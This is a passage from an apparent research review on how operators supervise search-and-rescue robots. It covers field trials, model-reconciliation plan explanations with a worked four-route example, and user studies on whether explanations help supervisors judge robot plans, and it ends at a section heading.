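Part of that gap may come from the order of the missions, because an operator can confirm objects faster after seeing them on an earlier mission. Nobody had told the operators to report quickly, either, and they would presumably hurry for a living person. Still, the example shows how supervising rescue robots can delay finding people, which is the robots' purpose.

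### Optional or out of sight

Robinson and colleagues interviewed the operators after every mission and saw a possible shift "from 'operator as necessary' to 'operator as optional'". Much in the interviews supports this. After one unguided run, an operator said the robots "really smashed it out". After a guided run, an operator said "I don't think I needed probably any involvement to be honest". The operators also recalled a cave mission where they took over because they lacked confidence in the autonomy, and rolled robots over and damaged them.

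An operator watching an unguided run thought the robots had chosen paths that would leave them too little time to cover the course. They covered it quickly, and he admitted, "I think I predicted incorrectly". With full control, he might well have changed a plan that was working. The bidding system makes this kind of mistake easy, because a robot's choice can depend on where the others are. An operator who sees a robot pass an opening may not realise that another robot is already on its way there.

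But the operators also said they could not see some problems. After one mission, an operator said that he needed to intervene only when a robot did something adverse, and "that should be pretty obvious". In the same interview, he said that if a robot had a motor fault, "I don't really have a way of knowing". He would find out only when he got round to that robot and noticed that it hadn't moved, so he asked for alerts.

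Another operator had worried that a Spot would enter a playground full of rocks, where it would almost certainly have fallen, but it stayed out. "Luckily, autonomy chose not to do that", he said, and added that he would trust the robots more if he knew that a Spot could sense the danger. He could not tell from the good result whether the robot had recognised the danger or had merely happened to go elsewhere. A short explanation could have made this clear and helped him decide whether to let it near similar ground on the next mission.

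Robinson and colleagues conclude that the operators at times could not tell what the robots intended to do, but the quotations they give are less clear-cut. In one, an operator explains quite precisely that the robots got stuck outdoors because they detected huge "frontiers", the boundaries between mapped and unmapped space, and kept treating them as areas to explore. He understood this behaviour because he had spent some 100 hours with the system. A fire officer with 45 minutes of training, like the firefighters in the tunnel, would probably have seen only a robot wandering about in the open.

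The case for making the operator optional therefore depends heavily on average performance. If a rescue service could accept one poor search in six, it could let these robots search similar terrain on their own and have its operator check detections. But a service seldom knows beforehand which search will go badly, and in the bad run here the robots missed most of the objects. A real site would also lack the prepared radio relays and safety observers. Robinson and colleagues still recommend human-robot teams.

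The opposite reading, that autonomy hides the moments when the supervisor is needed, fits the motor fault and the areas that no robot visits, but not the narrow gap, at least for these operators. The man watching the narrow-gap mission could see what was wrong, and only the rules of the experiment stopped him from helping. But a robot standing still in one window among several does not attract attention the way a tipped-over robot does, and neither does a corridor that nobody has entered. Even in a guided mission, an operator realised only towards the end that he had missed a whole branch of the course.

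Alerts would help with a motor fault, which the robot can measure, but they might not have helped at the narrow gap. The software had no task there, so it may have had no failure to register. In such a case, the supervisor has to notice the empty part of the map and ask why no robot is going there. If the interface had let the supervisor ask this and had answered "no task exists beyond this gap", it would have exposed the problem in seconds.

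These findings make it likely that a supervisor of capable robots has little to do most of the time but is badly needed for a few minutes at unpredictable times. A supervisor who lacks information can interfere with a good plan, as Robinson and colleagues suspect their operators sometimes did, or overlook a robot in trouble. After watching the robots succeed, the operators said they would intervene less in future. That is reasonable on similar courses, but their new trust rested mainly on results, so it would give them little help in recognising a run in which the robots fail.

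Comparing the Italian firefighters with the Australian operators does not show how much explanations would help. The Australians had better robots and far more experience, and they ran several machines at once, which made steering unattractive. One said, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". Any of these differences could explain why they let the robots work on their own. Neither programme ran a direct test, which would give people with modest training the same robots with and without explanations.

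### The DARPA Triage Challenge, 2026

The most recent large field trial suggests that people still control the robots manually for much of the time. RoboScout's operators did so for almost 40% of each run, compared with two minutes in thirty for the Australian operators, though the comparison is loose because the robots had different jobs. Besides looking for people, RoboScout's three Spots measured casualties' vital signs without touching them, according to UA.News. A camera below the gripper recorded slight changes in the colour of the face to estimate heart rate, and a 3D camera tracked the movement of the chest. Holding a camera steady in front of an injured person's face may require more manual control than exploring a corridor.

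The robots clearly helped in the semi-final, where they worked with two medics in two 25-minute scenarios, the aftermath of a tornado by day and an attack on a military base by night. The medics and robots together found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half. The team also identified three people who had at first seemed stable but were deteriorating from internal bleeding. DARPA's director, quoted by Herschbach, said the competition had proved the superiority of human-machine teams. The results support that claim when the comparison is with medics working alone, but they do not show how the same robots would have done without manual control, which is the comparison the Australian study made.

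RoboScout's software also makes a new kind of judgement for people to supervise. Derek Paley, who leads the team, describes the software as an inference engine that combines past and live observations to deduce a casualty's condition, including aspects that no sensor can observe directly, and the priority for evacuation. A medic can see that a robot has stopped at a doorway but cannot see internal bleeding, so a coloured pin on a tablet gives them a priority without showing the evidence behind it. Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the programme for DARPA, noted that the teams' models still need checking against data from real trauma patients, because the teams had trained them mainly under simulated conditions.

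## A robot and its commander with different maps

The firefighters in the Italian tunnel and the operators in Brisbane could not always tell why a robot acted as it did. In 2017, researchers at Arizona State University published a theory of what a robot should tell people in that position. Most earlier planning software that explained its plans justified them using its own model of the task, which helps an engineer who knows that model but not someone with different beliefs about the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* calls such an explanation a soliloquy and proposes model reconciliation instead, which starts from the person's mistaken beliefs.

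### Two models of one building

A planning model contains the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, required conditions, and effects. The robot plans with its own model, while the supervisor (the "commander" in the researchers' rescue examples) judges the plan by their own mental model.

Suppose four routes lead to a victim, each rated by its travel time in minutes. The commander has a map from before the disaster, while the robot has observed the inside of the building.

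| Route | Cost | On the commander's map | In fact, and in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Clear | Blocked |
| B | 6 | Blocked | Open |
| C | 9 | Clear | Clear |
| D | 5 | Shut by a door | Door open, but the floor has fallen |

The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions if it reaches the goal, and infinite if it can't. The same plan can have a different cost in each model. In the robot's model, A and D have infinite cost, so B is the best route, with a cost of 6. In the commander's model, B and D have infinite cost, and A is the best route, with a cost of 4. When the robot takes B, the commander sees it pass a short route that the commander's map shows as clear and head for one it shows as blocked.

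Write R for the robot's model, H for the commander's model and E for a set of updates to it. Let best(M) stand for the cost of the cheapest plan in a model M. The theory starts from a plan that is the best in the robot's model:

cost(plan, R) = best(R)

The robot then needs a set of updates after which the same plan is also the best in the commander's model:

cost(plan, H + E) = best(H + E)

Each update adds or removes a single belief, and it can only bring the commander's model closer to the robot's. Because the explanation is contrastive, it has to make the robot's plan the best one in the commander's model, not just a possible one. The commander has not said which other route they had in mind, so the explanation has to justify the plan against every alternative.

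### Four ways to explain the detour

The two models differ in four facts: A is blocked, B is open, D's door is open and D's floor has fallen. A model patch explanation gives the commander all four. It always works, since the commander ends up with the robot's model, and it takes almost no computation. But a collapsed building may differ from its map in many places, most of them irrelevant to the robot's route.

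A plan patch explanation covers only the differences that concern the plan. In the original definition, these are the costs, conditions and effects of the plan's actions. Applied to a map, they are the facts about the passages the robot will use, so the explanation here is "B is open". The commander now accepts that the robot can use B, but still believes that A is clear and two minutes shorter, so the plan seems wasteful to them.

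The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of updates that makes the robot's plan the best one. Here, the updates are "A is blocked" and "B is open". Neither is enough by itself, because a commander who heard only that A was blocked would expect C. Given both, the commander expects B, which costs 6, rather than C, which costs 9. The commander still wrongly believes that D's door is shut and its floor is sound, but as long as they hold both beliefs, they will not expect the robot to go that way.

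Now suppose a firefighter reports over the radio that D's door is open. The report is true, but the commander's map now shows D as a usable route with a cost of 5, so B looks like a mistake again. The minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the smallest set of updates that keeps the plan best whatever further true corrections the commander receives. Here it adds "D's floor has fallen", which brings the total to three updates. The robot can leave out the door, because opening it doesn't make D usable while the floor is missing.

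| Explanation | Updates | Best route for the commander | After news that D's door is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | A (4) | A (4) |
| Plan patch: B open | 1 | A (4) | A (4) |
| Minimally complete: A blocked, B open | 2 | B (6) | D (5) |
| Minimally monotonic: A blocked, B open, D's floor fallen | 3 | B (6) | B (6) |
| Model patch: all four differences | 4 | B (6) | B (6) |

A commander at a real incident hears from other people all the time, so the third update is probably worth the few seconds it takes. In a search with one robot and no other source of news, the two-part explanation would be enough.

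The same definitions apply to misunderstandings about the robot. The Arizona State researchers use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which can topple if it drives before tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Someone who knows none of this will think tucking is a waste of time, and the minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate lowering action and decide the plan is faulty. The minimally monotonic explanation avoids this by giving two different facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The longer explanation doesn't include the short one here, so a robot that begins with the short version and extends it later may waste a message.

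The operators who forgot about safe mode in the experiment by Drury and colleagues were also missing an update about a condition on the robot's movement.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find the minimally complete explanation, the robot searches through corrected versions of the commander's model. It checks all versions with one correction before any with two, so the first version that works gives the shortest explanation. In the example, the search goes like this:

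1. With no corrections, the best route is A.
2. With one correction, "A is blocked" makes C the best route. Each of the other three corrections leaves A as the best.
3. With two corrections, "A is blocked" and "B is open" make B the best route, so the search stops.

There are six possible pairs of corrections, so the search could check up to eleven versions in all. To save time, the program first tries corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan the commander would expect, so it would try the pair about A and B before the pair that concerns only D.

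The search for the minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model and adding back the commander's false beliefs to find the largest group that the robot can safely leave uncorrected. If the commander believes A is clear, A becomes the best route. If they believe B is blocked, the robot's plan fails. If they believe D's floor is sound while its door is open, D becomes the best route. Only the belief that the door is shut does no harm. The program can skip every larger group that contains a harmful belief, so it stops here and puts everything except the door into the explanation. With this shortcut, the program examined between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 possible versions in four test problems with ten differences each.

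The researchers tested both searches on standard planning problems, introducing random differences between the models. In problems about stacking blocks, the models differed in ten places, but the minimally complete explanations needed only two or three updates and the minimally monotonic ones three to five. The savings were smaller in a set of delivery problems, where the models differed in five places and both kinds of explanation needed four or five updates. How much a robot can leave out therefore depends heavily on how many of the differences affect its plan.

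Time is a more serious problem. The search for a minimally complete explanation of a block-stacking plan took between 2 and 19 seconds when there were three differences between the models, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when there were ten. The average robot run at the World Trade Center lasted less than seven minutes. Computers have become faster since 2017, but the search time grows exponentially with the number of differences, so a faster computer can handle only a few more differences.

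The search is slow mainly because the robot has to solve a new planning problem for every version it checks. The researchers tried a faster test with three conditions. The robot's plan must work in the corrected model. Either the plan's cost must be lower than before, or the commander's expected plan must no longer work. Every action in the robot's plan must also contribute something. In 10 of the 12 test problems, this test gave an explanation of the same size as the exact search, but in two delivery problems it stopped at three updates where the exact search needed five.

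The four routes show how that can go wrong. After the single correction "B is open", route B works, its cost has dropped from infinite to 6, and it has no wasted actions. A robot using the quicker test would stop there and give the commander an explanation that still leaves route A looking better.

### Choosing a route that needs less explanation

A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by choosing an explicable plan, one that matches what the commander expects. In the 2017 theory, such a plan reaches the goal in the robot's model and is close to optimal in the commander's. No route in the example is fully explicable, because the commander expects A, which is blocked. C works in both models, but the commander would think it five minutes slower than necessary.

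*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) also gives a looser, basic definition, under which the robot looks for the most efficient plan that works in both models. Route C would meet this definition, but the definition only ensures that the commander thinks the plan will succeed, not that it seems sensible.

A balanced plan combines a change of route with a shorter explanation. The robot takes C and tells the commander only that A is blocked. The commander's map shows B as blocked and D as shut, so C is now the best route on that map. This plan requires one fewer update but adds three minutes to the journey.

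If each update counts as *x* minutes of delay, taking B totals 6 + 2*x* and taking C totals 9 + *x*, so C is better only when *x* is more than 3. It is hard to justify making a trapped person wait three more minutes to avoid sending one short message, unless the radio link is almost dead. The balanced plan also leaves the commander believing that B is blocked, although B is the quickest open route to the victim and a stretcher team may soon need it.

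Sreedharan and colleagues' program plans the route and the explanation together. It keeps two copies of every fact, one for what is true and one for what the commander believes. The robot may take an action only if it is possible according to both copies. An explanation is another action, with its own penalty, that changes the commander's copy, so ordinary planning software can choose between driving further and explaining more. This only guarantees that the commander will think the plan possible, so the program also rejects any plan that would still look worse to the commander than some alternative. It solved 39 of 75 test problems, compared with 22 for an earlier method that searched through models.

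In their rescue example, an ordinary move costs 10. When a message cost 1, the robot took its best route and gave two updates. When a message cost 100, it went through a door instead and gave one update. It did not need to explain that the door was unlocked, because the commander would see it open. The researchers then replaced the rule that the plan had to look best to the commander with a penalty for plans that did not. The robot took the same route through the door and explained nothing.

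The penalty settings therefore determine how much the robot tells the commander. If a designer sets a high penalty on messages to avoid distracting the commander, the robot may take longer routes and leave the commander's map out of date. In a rescue, it would make more sense to set the penalty low and let the robot depart from its best route only when the link or the commander is badly overloaded.

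### When the robot does not know what the commander believes

All this assumes the robot has an accurate copy of the commander's model. The 2017 paper acknowledges that in practice a robot would have to learn the model, but sets that problem aside to concentrate on explanations. During a rescue, the robot may well know which map the commander is using, but not what the commander has just been told over the radio.

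Some of the robot's mistakes about the commander's beliefs are harmless. If the commander already knows that A is blocked, the robot only repeats a known fact. But if the commander knows that D's door is open and the robot doesn't realize that the commander knows, the two-part explanation fails, because the commander will expect the robot to take D. The minimally monotonic explanation would still work, because it allows for any true fact the commander might have learned.

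No explanation type protects against a false belief that the robot doesn't know about. Suppose the commander remembers a staircase that builders removed years ago and thinks it offers a fifth route, costing 3. The robot's list of differences does not include the staircase, so even after the full model patch, the commander would still see B as a detour.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes how a robot can handle uncertainty about the commander's model. The robot marks the facts it is unsure of, and with *k* such facts there are 2^*k* possible models. It then looks for a conformant explanation, one that makes its plan the best in all of them. To avoid checking every model, it builds two versions, one in which the uncertain facts all make plans as easy as possible and one in which they all make plans as hard as possible. If its plan is the best in the easy version and works in the hard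 one, it is the best in every version in between.

For example, the robot might be 80% sure that the commander believes D's door is shut. If the robot is right about everything else, the two-part explanation has an 80% chance of working and the three-part explanation is certain to work. The robot could also ask, "Do you know that D's door is open?" and mention the floor only if the answer is yes. With so few routes, asking takes as long as mentioning the floor. Questions are more useful when one answer can settle many uncertain facts, but answering them also takes a busy person's attention.

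If the robot has no estimate of the commander's model, it can learn from other people's reactions. Researchers show people the steps of various plans together with facts about the robot's model, and record which steps make sense to them. Software learns to predict these judgements, and the robot then sends the set of facts that should make every step acceptable with the least communication. This requires the people in the training data to think like the eventual commander. The method might teach a robot how firefighters usually read a map, but not what a particular commander heard a minute ago. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) also warn in their survey of the field, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, that explanations chosen this way may satisfy people without being true.

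A simpler approach is to assume that the commander's model is a less detailed version of the robot's. This suits a beginner who is missing some facts, but not a commander with an old map. Leaving out details can make a plan look easier than it is, but it can never make an open route look blocked.

### Expectations that change during the mission

A commander also learns from watching the robot. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that the robot should account for this when it plans. In their example, a robot has to fetch four valuables from a burning building. The supervisor expects the shortest path, but the robot is sensitive to heat and avoids long corridors near the fire. After the first detour, the supervisor can guess the reason and will then expect the robot to keep away from the fire.

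The robot's shortest path would confuse the supervisor at this point because it later uses a short passage beside the fire. Hanni and Zhang's method chooses a slightly longer path that avoids that passage as well, so each move agrees with what the supervisor has learned from the earlier ones.

The method gives every possible version of the supervisor's model a probability. After each action, it raises the probability of the versions that would have led to that action. It scores a plan by how likely the supervisor is to expect each step when it happens, minus the plan's weighted cost. Hanni and Zhang tried this with 60 people who watched the schedule of a simulated taxi, and the participants revised their beliefs about the traffic as the taxi made its choices.

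In the four-route example, the robot could drive to the entrance of A, point its camera at the rubble and then turn towards B. The commander would learn, without any message, that A is blocked. But Hanni and Zhang assume that the person can observe every action, and a supervisor with a dim video feed often can't. If the rubble doesn't show up on the screen, the commander sees the robot turn away for no apparent reason. Their method also requires the true explanation to be among the possibilities it considers, which is the same weakness seen in the forgotten staircase example.

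### When the commander cannot work out the best plan

The 2017 theory also assumes that the commander can plan as well as the robot. A person can easily compare four routes, but comparing the options of several robots in a large building is harder. The Brisbane operator who wrongly expected his robots to run out of time may have had all the relevant facts and still misjudged what followed from them. Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call inference reconciliation, where the person needs help with the reasoning rather than the facts.

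If the commander can't identify the best plan, a complete explanation may include unnecessary detail, because it rules out routes they would never have thought of. It may also fail to convince them, because they may not see that the corrected map makes B the best choice.

One remedy, which the 2017 paper suggests as future work, is to accept a plan that is close enough to the best. If the commander doesn't mind losing two minutes, "B is open" is a sufficient explanation in the example, even though A still looks shorter. Another remedy is to compare the robot's plan only with the alternatives the commander has in mind. If the commander asks "Why not C?", the robot need only reply that B is open, since B takes 6 minutes and C takes 9. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also suggests showing the person one specific alternative and how much worse it would be. A single example is much easier to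 follow than a proof, though it doesn't show that every other plan is worse.

### Letting the commander ask

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) start from the person's question, so their planner does not need to know what that person believes. They first asked 15 people to question plans in three scenarios. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and about 90% of all the questions were contrastive and concerned a specific decision in the plan. Most often, in 75 questions, people asked why the plan included a certain action.

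In their method, the software turns each question into an extra rule for the planner, which makes a new plan that obeys the rule. The person can compare the new plan with the original, add more rules, drop some or stop. If the commander asks why the robot is not using C, the planner has to produce a plan that uses C, which takes nine minutes instead of six. If the commander asks the same about A, the planner finds no plan that uses A.

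This avoids both assumptions discussed above. The planner does not have to guess the commander's beliefs, and the commander does not have to work out the best plan. The commander may have no alternative in mind and simply want to see what else is possible. However, the commander has to notice something worth asking about and spend time on questions, and the two sides need the same names for places and actions.

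The method is less suited to a changed map than model reconciliation is. Krarup and colleagues focus on cases where the person and the planner have largely the same facts but different criteria for a good plan. When the planner finds no way through A, the commander learns that it found none, but not that there is rubble in A.

Each question can only add a restriction to the robot's own model. A commander who suspects that the robot's sensor is wrong about A cannot ask what the robot would do if A were clear, because that would mean removing a restriction. However often the commander asks about A, the planner will search the same faulty model and find no route.

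## Experiments on explaining a changed map

Model reconciliation assumes that a person given the right corrections to a map will recognise that the robot's plan is best. Researchers at Arizona State University tested this in 2018, with people playing the robot and the commander. Three years earlier, Cade Bartlett, a master's student there, had studied how two people cope with a wrong map when one is inside a building and the other outside.

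### Two people and an outdated map

Bartlett (2015), in *Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue*, had 20 pairs of people search an office building in the video game Minecraft. One person moved through the building on a computer. The other, acting as a teammate outside the building, sat behind a divider and could talk to their partner but not see the screen. This person noted on a paper map what was in each of the 18 rooms. The map showed the building before an earthquake, so some of its walls and doorways were wrong. Coloured boxes represented survivors and hazards. Each pair had 15 minutes, and some survivors counted only if the pair reached them in the first 8.

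In half the pairs, the person inside acted as a remote-controlled robot, while the person outside had the only map, planned the search and gave the orders. In the other half, the person inside acted as an intelligent robot, planned the search and changed the plan when necessary. Both people in these pairs had the map and the plan, and could discuss the plan for three minutes before the search.

The people outside had a lower workload with an independent partner, averaging 5.9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 9.8 for those who gave the orders. They also spoke less, about 230 words instead of 940. The independent pairs scored higher too, with 22.6 points out of 38 against 17.5, but the evidence for this difference is weaker. Bartlett found it significant after adjusting for five other measures, four of which came from one short test of spatial ability. Without the adjustment, the gap is about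 1.4 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce.

The independent pairs also had a shared map and a briefing. Someone who has just discussed the plan with the person who made it has less to ask about later, so autonomy alone may not explain the lower workload.

People changed what they said as well as how much they said. When the person inside was independent, orders fell from 19% of a pair's messages to 2%, reports of box locations rose from 11% to 22%, and reports of what the speaker was doing rose from 4% to 12%. Bartlett put all questions into one category, so the counts do not show which facts the person outside asked for most. Questions made up 10% of messages in lower-scoring pairs and 6% in higher-scoring pairs, though this difference, too, could be due to chance.

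### What went with better maps

Bartlett also marked every message about a mismatch between the map and the building. These made up 11% of messages in the ten best pairs and 6% in the other ten. Most came from the person inside, who encountered the missing doorways. Bartlett points out that a successful pair may simply get further and meet more obstacles, so the difference doesn't show that talking about mismatches makes a search more successful.

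Eleven of the 20 people outside numbered the rooms on their map without being told to. They recorded the contents of 9.7 rooms correctly on average, compared with 5.4 for those who did not use numbers. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and numbering may just be a habit of well-organised people. Numbering did not noticeably reduce the number of words a pair needed. Still, room numbers are easy to add to any interface, and a supervisor must know which room is 203 to use a message such as "203 is blocked".

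There is only weak evidence that an independent partner improves the outside person's knowledge of the building. *Human-robot teaming in urban search and rescue* (Bartlett and Cooke, 2015), the published version of the study, reports better situation awareness with such a partner. But in the thesis, people with this partner recorded 9.0 rooms correctly and the others 6.6, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.3).

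The "robot" in this study was also a person, who could understand any question and guess what their partner believed. The 2018 experiments examined whether people explain a plan as the theory prescribes, and whether they understand such explanations.

### People in the robot's place

The 2018 paper shares its main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, with the previous year's theory paper. In its first experiment, participants played the robot. They saw the true map, marked with a planned route, beside their teammate's map, which showed rubble in different places. They marked corrections on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the plan would work and was the best available. Each participant explained 12 plans.

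Twelve participants could explain as much as they liked, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the two maps. Ten others had to give only the information they thought necessary, and most of their explanations were minimally complete, meaning they contained the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan the best one. The researchers suggest that the first group explained everything because the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry.

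They also conclude that people would prefer minimal explanations when communication is limited. But the second group's instructions nearly defined a minimally complete explanation, so the experiment does not quite show a preference. It does show that people without training can usually find such an explanation on a small map. Nobody received these explanations, so the experiment did not test whether they would convince a teammate.

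Most participants agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain their plans, but they were less sure that the corrections were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the route with particular alternatives or worked out how much effort each would take. Others left out a correction because the teammate would see the robot drive through a supposedly blocked corridor and conclude that it was clear of rubble. Omitting the correction saves a message when the robot has already made the journey, but it does not help a commander who has to approve the plan beforehand.

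### People in the commander's place

In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. Each worked through the same 12 maps in a computer game, knowing that the robot's map might differ from theirs. The robot proposed a route, and the participant had to decide whether it was the best one or merely one that would work. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map, or skip to the next map.

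Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points each time they requested an explanation, but none for skipping. They received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their score. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan the robot could not carry out.

These rules deducted few points for requesting an explanation. A participant who requested one for every plan and judged all 12 correctly would have scored 540 points, just enough for the top bonus. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so a request made up for its deduction if it raised the chance of a right answer by about 7 percentage points.

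According to the researchers, participants who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". The strongest evidence comes from the plan patches, which correct only the parts of the map that the robot's route uses. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), a plan patch showed that the route would work but not that it was the best, and participants generally recognised this. If they had treated any explanation as a reason to approve, they would have called these routes the best.

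However, the researchers counted "it works, but it isn't the best" as the correct answer in these cases, even though the robot's route was the best. That answer followed from what the participant knew, but in a real search it would leave a commander thinking that the robot was wasting time.

This part of the analysis covered only people who had asked for an explanation, and the experiment had no comparison group that could not ask for one. The results therefore show that people can usually draw the right conclusion from such explanations, but not how much the explanations improved their judgement. Participants also rated the explanations as helpful and easy to understand.

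### Shorter explanations and longer routes

On half of the maps, some participants received a plan that was not the robot's best. This was either an explicable plan, which already matched the participant's map, or a balanced plan, which came with a shorter explanation. The table shows the averages. The figure of 2.5 updates is for minimally complete explanations.

| Plan | Updates to the commander's map | Cost of the plan to the robot |
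|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable plan | None | 16 |

A balanced plan saved an average of 1.5 updates and added 3 to the plan's cost, or 2 for each update saved. Eliminating the last update added another 7.5. The explicable plans therefore cost almost three times as much as the best ones, and spared the commander two or three updates. These averages come from 124 plans with minimal explanations, 25 balanced plans and 40 explicable ones. Not every map had all three versions, so some of the difference between the plans may come from the maps.

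The balanced plans did not reduce the number of questions either. Participants asked about them roughly as often as about the robot's best plans, because both looked wasteful on an uncorrected map. The robot's route had a plan cost about 50% higher, and the only benefit was a shorter answer when the commander still had to stop and ask.

Participants asked less often about explicable plans, as the theory predicts, but they still requested an explanation about a third of the time, even though these plans were designed to need none. The researchers attribute the requests partly to the game, which encouraged caution, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route. The warning about the 400-point penalty could easily have made participants cautious. Anyone who thought a plan had a 2% chance of being impossible, and that an explanation would reveal this, could expect to save 8 points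 by giving up 5 for the explanation.

A plan shown in an interface may not look right to the commander even when it matches the commander's map. A person who has not compared the routes may want confirmation that the obvious one is still open. The explicable plans came with an empty explanation, but "Your map is correct along this route" would have been useful.

### Frequent and rare askers

The participants seemed to fall into two groups, those who asked about most of the plans that looked wrong to them and those who seldom asked. The researchers suggest that a robot could learn which kind of commander it is working with and adjust how much it explains. With only 27 people, though, two groups could appear by chance. The paper also refers to 382 plans that needed an explanation, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have seen only 324 plans.

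If the split is real, a robot should be careful about explaining less to people who seldom ask. They may understand the plans well, dislike losing points, or not notice that anything is wrong. Explaining less would make the last group even less likely to notice a problem.

### No dangerous plans

The researchers announced the 400-point penalty to discourage guessing, but the robot could carry out every plan in the set, so a participant who would have approved any plan with an explanation attached was never penalized for it. This is the study's main limitation. The results show whether explanations help people accept workable plans, but not whether they help a supervisor catch a dangerous one.

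The robot's map was also always right, so participants could treat every correction as fact, whereas a real supervisor has to allow for faulty sensors. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game. That was reasonable, since the robot never made a mistake, but the same explanations might have increased their trust in an unreliable robot just as much.

A test of oversight would show people a mix of sound plans and plans that fail, including some where the robot is wrong about the building, and count how many of each kind they approve. If explanations raised approval of both kinds equally, they would make the robot more persuasive but not safer.

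Other limits are less serious. The participants were aged 18 to 31, and those in the first experiment were students. The maps did not change during a task, and participants had no emergency, radio traffic or second job to deal with. Experienced fire officers might read the maps better, but time pressure and interruptions would probably make them worse at working through several corrections.

### Later tests

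The Arizona State experiments are still an important part of the evidence for model reconciliation. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites them as showing that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans to people. "Natural" fits the first experiment fairly well, but the experiments support "effective" only for judging workable plans against a true map.

Some later work has tried to shorten the explanations further. For *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), researchers recruited 45 online workers to judge which steps in a robot's behaviour made sense, and trained software to predict their answers. The software produced explanations shorter than the minimally complete ones. But the researchers first removed seven people who had found nothing puzzling in behaviour that came without an explanation. Removing them makes sense when the aim is to learn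 what puzzles people, but such people are important to oversight because a supervisor who finds nothing odd will not ask for an explanation.

Laboratory studies also avoid having to find out what a person believes, because they supply the beliefs. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) describes a study of 97 people, some of whom received a single explanation while others could choose questions to ask. The researchers calculated the single explanation by assuming that participants believed the information in the study's introduction. A robot in a collapsed building has no such introduction. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) proposes estimating a person's model from a dialogue instead, but its experiments ran over four or five rounds, which may be more than a busy commander has time for.

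Two studies from 2026 tested contrastive explanations without model reconciliation. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) analysed responses from 104 people who read scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each person received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both machines, but neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects that explanations can be too long or too complex.

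In one scenario with the pancake robot, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. The contrastive version explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Perhaps tossing the pancake had never occurred to people, so this version addressed a question they didn't have.

In the other study, *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervised a system that steers ships away from collisions. They generally liked the contrastive explanations but reported a higher workload. One participant said that seeing the alternatives made it easier to accept the proposed manoeuvre. As in the map game, though, making a manoeuvre easier to accept helps only when the manoeuvre is sound. Winikoff's results have the same limit, because he treats both of his machines as trustworthy.

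The test in *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap, although it did not use model reconciliation. In it, 93 people predicted whether a robot's plans would succeed, and four of the five plans failed. Participants saw either a video of the robot's three-dimensional map or a simulation of the robot carrying out the plan. The simulation improved accuracy by up to 18% on average for plans that failed because the robot could not perform a step. The improvement was not significant for plans in which every step worked but the result might be wrong.

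One of the failed plans resembles the misunderstandings that model reconciliation is meant to correct. A one-armed robot had to put a mug in a fridge and picked up the mug before opening the door, an order that seems fine to a person with two hands. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation could display an error message at the failed step, so some participants may have read the answer there. Because all the plans in the category that improved were failures, a display that made people more suspicious in general would have produced the same gain.

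A rescue supervisor would face two further problems with this method. Building a detailed simulation like the one in the study took about an hour for a scene with about 30 objects, although a cruder version took five minutes. The simulation also contains only what the robot has mapped, so it can reveal a plan that makes no sense given that map, but not errors in the map itself.

Warning people about errors may not be enough either. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), researchers gave people directions in a navigation task and warned them at the start that some would be wrong. A wrong direction was always the opposite of the right one, so anyone who noticed the error also knew the correct way. Participants often struggled even when they knew a direction was wrong, because it looked right from where they were. A supervisor with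 an old map could struggle in the same way, since a bad plan may agree with everything on the map.

A supervisor who catches an error needs a way to correct the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* describes a system that allows this. If the robot won't open a drawer because its record shows the drawer as already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the software changes the record. The researchers have so far tested the accuracy of the system's answers but have not run a user study. The system gave the correct reason every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79% of the time when something else blocked an action. Adding a glossary of the robot's internal names raised the second figure to 92%.

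Unlike a user at home, who can look at the drawer, a rescue supervisor usually can't see the corridor, and the robot may have better information. A supervisor who trusts the old map could use the same function to overwrite the robot's correct record of a blocked passage and send the robot into the rubble.

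## An experiment on when the robot should explain

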